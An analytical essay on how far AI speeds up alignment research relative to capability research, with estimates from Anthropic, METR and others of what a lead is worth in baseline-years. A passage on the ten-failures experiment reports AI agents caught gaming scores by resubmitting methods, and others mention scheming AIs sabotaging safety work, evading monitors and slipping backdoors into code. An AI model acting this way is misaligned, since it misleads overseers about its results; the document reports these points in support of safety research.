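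Each new generation of AI also gives people another chance to make a mistake. If they have a 95% chance of judging each generation correctly, and their mistakes are independent, they have only a 77% chance of judging five in a row correctly. Carlsmith expects that some of the conceptual work will still be necessary on the way to superintelligence, so the AIs may have to do it after the handoff, largely unchecked.

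## How large the speedup is in practice

Nobody has measured how much AI speeds up alignment research as a whole. The nearest available measurement is for research that makes AI more capable, which at Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. If alignment research has sped up by the same amount, a six-month lead is worth about a year of alignment work at the earlier pace.

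People also report far larger speedups, some from the same company, but most of these are for single tasks. The speedup is smaller for an engineer's whole output, and smaller still for a research programme.

### Single tasks

The largest number comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026. Each time the company releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code four times faster.

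The 52x figure is how much faster the code ran, not how much faster Claude did research than a person would. To turn it into a research speedup, we would need to know how long Claude took and how long a person would need to match its result, if a person could. And if improving code like this takes up 5% of the time in a research programme, doing it instantly would speed up the whole programme by only about 1.05x.

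Two of Anthropic's other examples compare working times more directly. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, Claude found the cause and confirmed a fix in about two hours, instead of the usual two to three days. Assuming eight-hour workdays, that is 8 to 12 times as fast. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes to a class of errors. The engineer in charge thought this work would have taken a person four years. If Claude needed the whole month, it was 48 times as fast.

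These are successes that Anthropic chose to describe. Nobody would otherwise have made the 800 fixes, so the company gained work it had not considered worth four years of an engineer's time, rather than saving those four years.

Staff give lower figures for their work as a whole. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The company thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller. By October, users of its best internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

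METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, considers such polls very weak evidence. Two of its reasons, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), are that people put little effort into their answers and that a company speeds up less than its individual employees do. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic survey, METR (2026) also objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and noted that well-calibrated answers to such questions are hard to get.

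In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own view, has tried to work out what the eightfold rise implies about research. If engineers used to spend half their time on work other than coding, and each piece of code still needed as much of that other work, even instant coding could only double the amount of code. An eightfold rise would require coding to have taken up at least seven eighths of their time. More likely, the other work sped up too, or engineers now write code that they wouldn't have bothered with before.

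Some of this extra activity never becomes a finished product. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) describes a study of ordinary software work by Demirer, Musolff and Yang. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match. Expressed as speedups, these are up to 2.8x for activity and 1.3x for releases. Alignment research may turn more of its extra activity into finished work, but the number of experiments or papers would be a poor measure of progress toward a solution.

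### A whole company

METR has made the best measurement so far of an entire research programme. Its staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and data on computing power and staffing, and conducted about fifteen interviews.

METR based its main estimate on an index that combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. Anthropic's models' scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing its other evidence, METR settled on a speedup of about 2x, but would not be surprised by 1.3x or 3x.

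The estimate depends on how the analyst sets up the comparison. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other choices gave estimates from 1.1x to 2.9x, and that including other developers' models gave 1.4x. METR also warned that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look more impressive than it is. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and alignment research includes many that aren't, so AI may well have sped it up less.

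METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. On the 1.9x estimate, AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7x that of the earlier period. However, researchers already had some AI help during that period. If that help had made them 1.2 times as fast, the full speedup over having no AI would be about 2.1x.

Outsiders can't check much of this. The nonprofit METR states in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), arguing that revealing what drives the speedup would help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly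 how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

### Has Anthropic reached 2x?

The size of the speedup matters to Anthropic because its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of capability progress. In July 2026, Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 5 was below this threshold and not close to replacing the company's research scientists and engineers. The statement appears in the system card, the safety document Anthropic published with the model.

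Anthropic's August risk report put the speedup at "not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under 2x, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though Anthropic also considered it plausible that the true figure was above 2x. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the threshold.

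Anthropic's published estimates then rose. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi reports that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, gave a speedup of at least 1.5x. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7x. METR's figure is higher partly because it included newer models that Anthropic hadn't released.

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic wrote on 9 November that it didn't think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day it told investors that the company had met the threshold, judging by the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. The two statements are compatible because the first is about a single existing model and the second is about where the company is heading.

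Whether the speedup is 1.7x or 2x matters a good deal for Anthropic's policy but little for a lead-based plan. If METR's plausible range of 1.3x to 3x applies to alignment, a six-month lead gives between 0.65 and 1.5 baseline-years. The evidence supports 3x as an optimistic estimate of the present speedup, and gives no support to 10x or 100x for any whole research programme in 2026.

Even this speedup is only for one company, relative to its own past pace. The alignment field as a whole would speed up by less if everyone else kept working at their old pace.

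### Alignment problems with a score

The best direct evidence on alignment research is the experiment by Chen, Wen and Kirchner on ten common failures. For each failure, five AI agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research and a leaderboard of results, proposed a training method, and trained a small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the model, and the agent tried again.

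The researchers scored each method by the share of the gap between the untrained model and perfect behaviour that it closed. For each failure, they combined the benchmarks so that a method scored zero unless it improved every one. They also rejected methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

The 28 human researchers, who averaged two and a half years in AI safety, contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, with up to eight hours for each. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven failures. Anthropic reports that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans 20%.

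The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, or 8.6 hours on the four failures where a human idea had passed the ability checks and scored above zero. The speedup multiplier calculated from these times depends on what one divides by.

| Comparison for an average failure | Humans | AI agents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time, if the people work side by side | up to 8 hours | 6.4 hours | 1.25x |
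| Total working time | up to 34 hours | 32 hours | about 1x |
| Cost of that time | up to $5,100 | about $130 | about 40x |

The last row uses the study's rates of $150 an hour for a person and about $4 an hour for an agent, and leaves out the cost of the chips.

None of these ratios is an alignment speedup. The people couldn't test an idea and then improve it, while the agents did so repeatedly. The people's hours also didn't include writing the code or training the model. Chen and colleagues warn that this is not a direct comparison. They add that the AI's result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so luck probably inflates it.

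The speedup depends on how long a researcher would take to match the agents if she could keep testing and improving her idea, which we don't know. The agents would be 2.5 times as fast if she needed 16 working hours, and about 12 times as fast if she needed two 40-hour weeks. The experiment is consistent with either figure, and both would apply only to problems that already have good benchmarks.

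Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, so people weren't needed to choose the direction for this kind of problem. In an early test on a more realistic problem, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours training an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. The trained model scored 65% on alignment, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. But the test measured only the same ten failures, and Anthropic's full training has to deal with more than those.

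The agents also had to be monitored for cheating. A monitor caught it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly when agents resubmitted the same method hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the methods the study reported came from cheating. But these agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and people might have to spend much longer checking the work of agents that were.

An earlier experiment showed a similar gain on a harder problem. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues asked AI agents to work out how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. In roughly a week, two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the strong model's best. The agents closed 97%, working 800 hours in total and using about $18,000 of computing power. If the two people worked 80 hours in total, the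 agents worked ten times as long to close about four times as much of the gap. Their main advantage was that a developer could run many of them at once. The method didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as the ones companies sell.

### Problems without a score

AI has done worse on research whose quality a person has to judge. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Another run on one of the papers, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, had a similar outcome.

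Two papers are far too few to estimate a success rate, but they illustrate how a large speedup on one part of research can fail to produce a usable result. The agents may have done months of engineering in days, but the authors still had no result they would accept.

OpenAI reports more success with tasks that people define first. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the system completed successfully.

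How much this limits the speedup depends on how long the interventions take. Suppose half of a set of six-hour tasks need help. If a person spends one hour on each of those, the average is half an hour per task, so she can complete up to 12 times as many tasks as she could alone. If she spends three hours on each, she can complete only up to four times as many. Both figures leave out the tasks that failed and the time she spends choosing tasks and checking results.

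### More researchers working in parallel

An agent that works no faster than a person can still speed up research if it costs so little that a developer can run thousands. How much this helps depends on how quickly the benefit of extra researchers falls off. A simple way to describe it is

speedup = (labour multiplier)^*a*

where the exponent *a* is the elasticity of progress with respect to labour. At 0.5, 100 times the labour gives 10 times the progress, while at 0.3 it gives only 4 times. Small differences in the exponent have a huge effect on how much labour a planner needs.

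| Exponent | Labour needed for 3x | For 10x | For 100x |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 39x | 2,200x | 4.6 million x |
| 0.5 | 9x | 100x | 10,000x |
| 0.55 | 7x | 66x | 4,300x |
| 1 | 3x | 10x | 100x |

Greenblatt's value of 0.55 comes from a model of AI software progress that Tadepalli (2026) describes in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. Other guesses are close. Greenblatt's 2024 guess of a 3.2x speedup from ten times the labour implies an exponent of 0.5. The thought experiment about slow corporations implies at least 0.42, though part of that gain came from faster thinking and better staff. These are all guesses about capability research, and nobody has measured the exponent for alignment.

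METR's findings allow a rough check on the staff's estimate that AI made them 12 times as productive. METR observed a 2x speedup in Anthropic's progress. With an exponent of 0.55 and the same amount of computing power, that implies AI multiplied the company's research labour by about 3.5, whereas a 12-fold increase would have produced a 3.9x speedup. Either the staff overestimated their productivity more than threefold, or the exponent is only about 0.28. The comparison isn't exact, because the 12x describes users of the newest model in October and METR measured progress over the preceding year. But a planner can't safely combine the 12x with the 0.55 exponent, because together they imply nearly twice the speedup METR observed.

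Alignment may have a higher exponent than capability research. Wen and colleagues say that alignment has far more promising directions than people to follow them, so the first thousand extra researchers could work on things that nobody is doing now. AI agents may not spread out that way, though, because agents that have read the same papers tend to have the same ideas. In the experiment on ten failures, 98% of the methods for reducing sycophancy trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of those for power-seeking used the same general kind of training.

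Extra agents may also help more when they can learn from one another. When Chen and colleagues stopped the five agents from reading each other's results on sycophancy, the share of the gap the agents closed fell from 23% to 17%. The researchers tried this only once, so the difference could be due to chance.

### Computing power for experiments

Researchers need machines to test their ideas on, and a developer can add AI workers faster than it can build data centres. In Greenblatt's model

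software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45

so ten times the labour gives only a 3.5x speedup if the amount of computing power for experiments stays the same. If both grow tenfold, progress speeds up tenfold.

Tadepalli uses this to dispute how much of Anthropic's acceleration is due to AI. He argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power. If AI doubles the effective labour and the company doubles the computing power to match, progress doubles, but the extra labour alone would have made it only 1.46 times as fast. He estimates that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, rather than METR's 80%. If METR's figure of 1.9x for the total acceleration is right, AI alone would have raised the pace to less than about 1.45x.

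METR is confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. Tadepalli is talking about the computing power used to test ideas, so both could be right. Anthropic's account of research gives his argument some support, since the company says that large-scale progress depends mostly on how many experiments researchers can run and how quickly they get results.

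METR saw no sign that a shortage of computing power, data or new ideas would significantly slow capability progress over the next 12 months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks, so outsiders can't settle the question.

A leader that pauses capability work can also speed up alignment research by giving it the machines that were being used to build stronger AI. Suppose alignment had been using 2% of the company's computing power and now gets 50%. In Greenblatt's model, 25 times the computing power makes alignment research 4.3 times as fast. With ten times the labour as well, it would be about 15 times as fast. Only the 3.5x from the extra labour is due to AI, but the leader benefits from both. A company that spends its lead on safety without reassigning its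 machines would give up most of this gain.

Some alignment research needs very little computing power. The experiments on the ten failures took half an hour on one chip. But Chen and colleagues expect harder failures to appear only after an AI has worked on a task for days, so researchers may need many long runs to observe them.

This could slow the research drastically. At 150 attempts for each failure, five agents need 30 rounds. If each round took two days, the work that now fits into two days would take two months, or a third of a six-month lead. A developer with enough machines could run all 150 attempts at once, but then the agents couldn't learn from earlier attempts.

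### What 10x and 100x would take

Suppose Anthropic has a 2x speedup after multiplying its research labour by 3.5. With an exponent of 0.55 on labour and no increase in computing power, it would need about 19 times its current effective labour to reach 10x, and about 1,200 times to reach 100x. If computing power rose in step with labour, it would need five times as much of each for 10x and 50 times as much for 100x.

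More labour can produce a 10x speedup only if the fixed share is at most a tenth of the work, and a 100x speedup only if it is at most a hundredth. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI was still helping them mainly as an assistant. To reach 10x, AI would probably have to plan and carry out most projects on its own, with people checking selected results. At 100x, people would have almost no time to check anything.

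AI's judgement seems to be improving. Anthropic took 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong path, and asked its models what they would have done next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% for the best model of April 2026. The researchers had made a poor choice in every case, so these results don't show that the models have better judgement than people, but they do suggest that the models are catching up.

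For alignment, a 10x speedup would also require a way to score problems that don't have a score yet. Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a realistic test that agents can work on. They also suggest training AIs to predict the results of experiments, so that researchers run only the most promising long ones. If these ideas worked, more of alignment would resemble the ten failures, but they wouldn't help much with deciding which dangers to look for.

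A speedup of 2x in 2026 doesn't rule out 10x a year or two later. Measurements cover only the AI that researchers already have, and recent forecasts have been too low. Thezvi reports that METR's team hadn't expected to find a substantial acceleration, and that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. METR thinks there is a significant risk that progress will accelerate further.

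In the staff polls, the productivity that employees reported doubled within a few months, between Mythos 5 and the best internal model of October. If effective labour doubles every four months, Anthropic would go from 2x to 10x in about 17 months and to 100x in about three and a half years, even without more computing power. It would reach 10x around March 2028, the date by which OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher.

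This extrapolation depends on a trend between two informal polls and on an exponent that nobody has measured. If the exponent were 0.3, the same growth in labour would take about 31 months to produce a 10x speedup and more than six years to produce a 100x speedup.

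## Whether competitors speed up as well

AI systems that make alignment research ten times faster can probably speed up capability research too, and the leader's rivals will have similar systems before long. The rivals will then catch up sooner, so a large alignment speedup may come with a short lead.

Take a leader whose rivals would need six months to catch up at the pace they are moving today. If AI makes their capability research *c* times as fast, they need only 6/*c* months. The leader's alignment research meanwhile runs at *m* times the baseline pace, so

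work done during the lead = lead at today's pace × *m*/*c*

Here *m* is the alignment speedup and *c* the capability speedup. The table gives the baseline-years of alignment research that a six-month lead yields.

| Capability speedup of rivals | Calendar length of the lead | Alignment at 3x | At 10x | At 100x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1x | 6 months | 1.5 | 5 | 50 |
| 2x | 3 months | 0.75 | 2.5 | 25 |
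| 5x | 5 weeks | 0.3 | 1 | 10 |
| 10x | 18 days | 0.15 | 0.5 | 5 |

With a six-month lead and a 10x alignment speedup, a leader gets five years' worth of ordinary alignment research if its rivals don't accelerate, one year's worth if they accelerate fivefold, and six months' worth if they accelerate tenfold. With a 3x alignment speedup against rivals who have accelerated tenfold, it gets less than two months' worth. Whenever the two speedups are equal, they cancel out, and the leader gets six months' worth.

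The alignment speedup is measured against research without AI help, while *c* is measured against today's pace, which already includes some AI help. Capability research at Anthropic, for instance, recently ran about twice as fast as it had a year or two before. If rivals are already at 2x and later reach 10x, they will be five times as fast as they are today, so *c* is 5. A planner who used 10 would underestimate the work by half.

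Rivals also start from behind, with weaker AI than the leader has. Suppose their pace rises exponentially with their progress, from twice today's pace at the start of the gap to ten times at the end. They would close a six-month gap in

6 × (1/2 − 1/10) / ln 5 ≈ 1.5 months

which is the same as a constant *c* of 4. They would spend nearly 70% of that time on the first half of the gap, while their AIs were still fairly weak. If the leader sold access to its best model, though, they might be close to 10x from the first day.

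### Two meanings of a six-month lead

So far we have treated the lead as a gap in progress, measured by how long rivals would take to close it at today's pace. But people often use "a six-month lead" to mean that rivals will catch up in six calendar months, using whatever AI help they have by then. That figure already includes the rivals' acceleration, so dividing it by *c* would count the acceleration twice. With a calendar lead of six months and a 10x alignment speedup, the leader gets five baseline-years of alignment work, whatever the value of *c*.

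Finnveden uses the calendar meaning in his model of a coalition that pauses to work on alignment. In a footnote he explains that, to keep its lead, the coalition has to match the pace its competitors will have when they reach its present level, which may be much faster than their pace now. If the competitors will use AI to speed up their capability research, the coalition has to do so first, until that becomes too dangerous.

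When progress is accelerating, a constant calendar lead means a growing gap in progress. For example, suppose two companies follow the same path six months apart, and the pace on that path rises exponentially from 2x to 10x the original pace over those six months. The average is about 5x, so the second company has to make about two and a half years of progress at the original pace to reach the point where the first one stopped.

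Whether a gap widens like this depends on how rivals make progress. If each company has to reach each level on its own, the leader should keep most of its calendar lead. If rivals can copy the leader's methods, the gap may stay the same size or shrink, and they will close it faster as their AI improves.

Most of the lead-based plans use the calendar meaning. The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* assumes that other companies will overtake the leader within 1 to 12 months, so those figures need no correction. The two-month lead in *AI 2027* is probably a calendar lead too, since DeepCent takes about three months to close it while using AI heavily and fending off cyberattacks. The correction matters when someone compares today's models, finds one company six months ahead, and assumes that company will have six months to spend later, when everyone is moving faster.

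*AI 2040* tries to control *c* directly. Its Plan A keeps the United States and China level through a shared capability limit, described in *Introducing Plan A*, so nobody uses up a lead. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the deal would prohibit rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated AI research, so progress would continue at roughly its historical pace. Without such a rule, a gap that would take ten years to close at today's pace would take only one year at a *c* of 10.

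The deal would also require data centres that train frontier models to publish their architectures, training methods and alignment techniques, partly to speed up safety research. In a race, this would help rivals catch up. Under a shared limit, rivals could still learn from the published work but couldn't use it to go past the limit.

### How far ahead anyone is now

The lead that these plans need is hard to measure. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months on its capabilities index. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) adds that the gap has widened slightly since October 2025. The lag also depends on the test. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives about seven months on a furniture assembly benchmark, and *How far behind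 are open models?* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. These lags measure how long ago closed models were as good as open ones are now. If open developers needed four months to close the gap at today's pace, becoming five times as fast would cut that to about 24 days. A leader's nearest rival may also be another closed developer, which could be much less than four months behind. The time a model spends at the top of an index is no better a measure, because a rival can take first place with a model it finished months earlier. Neither measure includes the models that companies keep to themselves, on which a lead-based plan depends heavily.

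### Which research speeds up first

If capability research sped up 10x while alignment research stayed at its unaided pace, a gap of six months at today's pace would allow only 18 days' worth of alignment work. If alignment research sped up 10x first, the same gap would allow five years' worth. The order could therefore change the amount of alignment work a hundredfold, at least for a while.

One forecaster has tried to predict the order in which ten areas of research, five in safety and five in capabilities, will reach a 10x speedup. At that speed, a field does in one year what would take ten with today's tools. The forecaster skimmed papers and read AI-written reports on researchers' daily work in each area, then rated each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors that make research easier for AI to speed up. Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT also rated the areas, and the forecaster took a weighted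 average that favored the human ratings.

The result was that most areas of capability research should reach 10x before most areas of safety research do. Averaging the published ratings within each group shows where the difference comes from.

| Factor, with its weight | Safety areas | Capability areas |
|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback on whether the work succeeded (2.5) | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Labour, rather than computing power, is the bottleneck (2.5) | 8.1 | 4.5 |
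| Engineering rather than new insight (1.5) | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks (1.0) | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies have an incentive to automate it (0.5) | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Little danger of sabotage by scheming AIs (0.4) | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Plenty of data to train on (0.2) | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Weighted average | 5.2 | 6.4 |

Agent scaffolding, the software around a model that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks, scored highest, at 7.35. Alignment theory scored lowest, at 4.04, because it depends on insight and progress is hard to judge. But some safety work scored higher than some capabilities work. Testing for dangerous capabilities scored 5.93, and AI control, which is work on keeping even a misaligned AI from doing harm, scored 5.78. Improvements to the main stage of training scored lower, at 5.37, because they depend so heavily on computing power.

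Most of the difference between the averages comes from feedback. Without it, safety would score 5.9 and capabilities 6.0. The forecast is less gloomy than it looks, because people can improve feedback. Chen and colleagues gave AI agents ten alignment failures that already had good benchmarks, and the agents made rapid progress on them. More benchmarks like these would move some safety research up the order, though probably not much of alignment theory.

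The forecaster spent about a week on the question and asks readers to treat the conclusions as tentative, since they are sensitive to the weights. The scores also don't measure how far apart the speedups will be. A gap of one point might mean two years or two months, and better AI might speed up all ten areas at almost the same time. The method also leaves out how easily people can divide the work and where human researchers would delay it. The forecaster still expects the areas to reach any speedup threshold between 2x and 30x in roughly the same order.

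One commenter thought the forecast was too pessimistic about safety, because measuring an AI's capabilities takes longer as the AI gets better. Once an AI can do most tasks that take a week, capability researchers need harder and longer tasks to see whether a change has improved it. Much safety research can still use tasks that take minutes or hours. The commenter conceded that this doesn't apply to making training cheaper, where researchers hold capability constant, or to the main stage of training, where they have a measure that is both quick and good.

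Another reader pointed out that some safety research can use large amounts of mediocre work. AI control research, for instance, benefits from many examples of an AI trying to slip a back door into code, even if the attempts would fool only an amateur. The forecaster agreed that this factor was missing and favoured control, but thought it would also favour generating training data, which is capability research.

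### How far alignment could keep up

There is also an argument that alignment research would speed up as much as capabilities research, or more. Computing power for experiments can't grow as fast as AI labour, so if alignment research depends less on computing power, the same increase in labour should help it more.

The *distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* weighs this advantage against the difficulty of checking safety research. It reports an estimate that safety research would speed up by about 3x on average while AI R&D acceleration rises from 3x to 15x. One version of the estimate calculates the safety speedup as the AI R&D acceleration to the power of 0.6. Thomas Larsen, one of the roadmap's authors, gives a very uncertain 80% range of 5x to 100x for AI R&D acceleration when the leader should pause.

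The next table raises both ends of that range, and 15x, to the power of 0.6. It assumes rivals work at the full capability speedup throughout the lead, which is a little pessimistic.

| Capability speedup | Alignment speedup | Baseline-years in six calendar months | Baseline-years in a six-month gap at today's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 2.6x | 1.3 | 0.26 |
| 15x | 5.1x | 2.5 | 0.17 |
| 100x | 16x | 7.9 | 0.08 |

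Faster AI helps the leader if the lead is a fixed amount of calendar time, but hurts if it is a fixed gap in progress. At the top of the range, a leader with a calendar lead gets six times as much alignment research as at the bottom, while one with a fixed gap gets less than a third as much. Under a fixed gap, the amount of research falls whenever alignment speeds up less than capabilities do. The last row may also be too optimistic, because in the roadmap's forecast safety research falls slightly further behind once AI passes 15x.

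The result also depends on whether "15x" refers to research labour or to progress. The table treats it as progress. If it refers to labour, Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 implies that capability research would speed up only 4.4x, close to the 5.1x for alignment. A six-month gap at today's pace would then yield about seven months' worth of alignment work, more than three times as much as if "15x" refers to progress.

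A leader can also choose what its AIs work on. If it raises the share of its AI labour on alignment from 5% to 50% when it pauses, alignment research speeds up by 3.5x in Greenblatt's model, or by 10x if computing power also rises tenfold. Rivals don't speed up as a result, so *m*/*c* rises by the same factor.

One critic doubts that companies will do this. They already put most of their many human researchers to work on capabilities, and may well do the same with AIs. The critic expects the leader to have a rival a few months behind and to say, as companies do now, that it has to stay ahead. A commenter replied that devoting a constant 5% to alignment might be enough for it to keep pace, because the AIs doing the work would become more capable as the problem became harder. Whether it would be enough depends on how hard alignment is compared with capability research. The commenter still thought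 that pausing for a few years at roughly human-level AI would massively improve the situation.

A company that won't pause could still give its safety researchers a head start. The forecaster suggests letting them use each new model for a month before anyone uses it for capability research. Each delay would shorten the leader's lead by up to a month, which is a lot for a company only three months ahead.

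The leader's AIs might also be able to slow its rivals down. *AI for AI safety*, an earlier essay in Carlsmith's series, describes two feedback loops. In one, more capable AI speeds up capability research, which produces more capable AI. In the other, people use AI they can trust to improve safety research, risk evaluation and their ability to restrain dangerous development. These improvements let them safely use more capable AI. Carlsmith is most frightened by scenarios where the first loop takes off, because people might then have to do a lot of alignment work very quickly.

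Restraint affects *c*. If the lead is a gap in progress, halving rivals' speed gains the leader as much alignment research as doubling its own alignment speedup. AIs could help bring about restraint by demonstrating dangers and by developing ways to verify an international agreement. One reader objected that the safety loop doesn't exist in the way the capability loop obviously does. They saw no reason to expect AI to be as useful for safety as for capabilities, and thought nobody's incentives would naturally produce such a loop.

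### When the gap may be widest

The ratio of *m* to *c* will probably change as AI improves, and a low ratio does more harm at some times than at others. One model of this uses the "safety tax", the amount developers have to invest in safety to stay safe at a given level of capability.

The model's author thinks the tax is fairly low for the first AIs that are about as smart as people, at least for existential risk. Such an AI would struggle to build up its own power or run a leading AI laboratory in secret, because it would need so much computing power. It might try to steer its own company from inside, but the company would have far more power over it and could watch for this. The tax is highest for mildly or moderately superintelligent AI. It probably falls for very advanced superintelligence, because by then researchers and their AIs should have worked out how to build minds that think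 safely without much oversight.

One kind of research is most likely to get far ahead of another during this same period, when AI may be superhuman at some fields and still poor at others. Before it, people still do much of the work of automating each field, so no field can get very far ahead. After it, AI should be able to automate any kind of research well, and progress will depend mostly on how people choose to allocate computing power.

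Alignment could in principle advance faster than capabilities. The model's author expects the opposite, because capabilities research has better metrics and alignment may take a kind of philosophical judgement that capabilities research doesn't need. The author isn't very confident in this, and suspects that simple metrics will matter less once AIs understand a field deeply enough to judge work in it themselves.

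A leader that pauses as soon as its AIs can take over alignment research would probably do so near the start of this period, when capability research is most likely to outpace alignment. Its own AIs would be relatively easy to handle, but its rivals would be entering that dangerous period.

It is also unclear how soon alignment would catch up with capabilities. One reader of the model gave only a 30 to 40% chance that a superintelligence would be philosophically competent by default, even if it was trying to do what people wanted. The reader argued that AI has improved fastest in subjects with clear right answers, and philosophy has hardly any. If so, the hardest parts of alignment could lag behind capabilities well after AI has become superhuman at almost everything else.

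## How much work is required, and whether that is what divides the plans

People who discuss short leads rarely say how many years of research alignment still needs. The best-known way to describe the size of the job is a scale by Chris Olah of Anthropic, which runs from "trivial" through "steam engine", "Apollo" and "P versus NP" to "impossible". P versus NP is an open question in computer science, roughly whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose answers they can quickly check. People who place alignment near the steam engine expect ordinary engineering to solve it, while those who place it near P versus NP expect to wait for an idea that nobody has had yet.

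For a 2026 essay, AI models estimated roughly how many person-years of effort lay behind the labels on the scale. The estimate for steam engines includes only safety work, such as boiler inspection and the thermodynamics that explained why boilers burst, while the one for Apollo includes all the rocketry that led to the Moon landings.

| Problem | Period | Person-years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | about 200 years | 15,000 to 30,000 |
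| Rocketry up to the end of Apollo | 69 years | 3.3 to 3.7 million |
| P versus NP, still unsolved | 55 years so far | 3,000 to 6,000 so far |
| AI safety | 25 years so far | 3,600 to 27,000 so far |

Mathematicians have put less work into P versus NP than engineers put into steam safety, and they still haven't solved it. So past Apollo, the scale measures how much a problem depends on a new idea, and adding people may not help much.

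The author then compares AI safety with older fields after a similar amount of work. Steam engineering reached 3,600 person-years around 1870. Engineers had safety valves and the first two laws of thermodynamics by then, but most of the detailed work remained. Rocketry reached 27,000 person-years around 1954. An American test missile had flown 200 miles and crashed, and most informed observers would have said a Moon landing was decades or generations away. The author thinks AI safety is somewhat further along than rocketry was then, but probably a harder problem than steam safety, and guesses that the field has done 10 to 20% of the work required.

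### From person-years to baseline-years

We can turn that guess into baseline-years if we know how fast the field has grown. Suppose it has grown by 25% a year. Then last year's work was 0.8 times this year's, the previous year's was 0.64 times this year's, and so on. These add up to 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5, so all the work so far equals about five years at the present pace. If that is 10 to 20% of the total, four to nine times as much remains, or 20 to 45 baseline-years.

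This calculation doesn't depend on the number of person-years, so the answer isn't affected by the AI models' widely differing estimates of that number. The author could find no clear reason for the disagreement. The growth rate matters more, since the answer would be about 31 to 69 baseline-years at 15% a year and about 14 to 32 at 40%.

To compare the other labels, we need a number of person-years. The essay's middle estimate is 10,000, which at 25% growth means the field now does about 2,000 a year. This is more than the 1,000 people assumed earlier because the essay's figure also includes part-time and academic work.

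| If alignment is as big as | Baseline-years left | Speedup needed with a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| Steam engine safety | 2.5 to 10 | 5x to 20x |
| The essay's own guess | 20 to 45 | 40x to 90x |
| Apollo | about 1,600 to 1,800 | about 3,300x to 3,700x |

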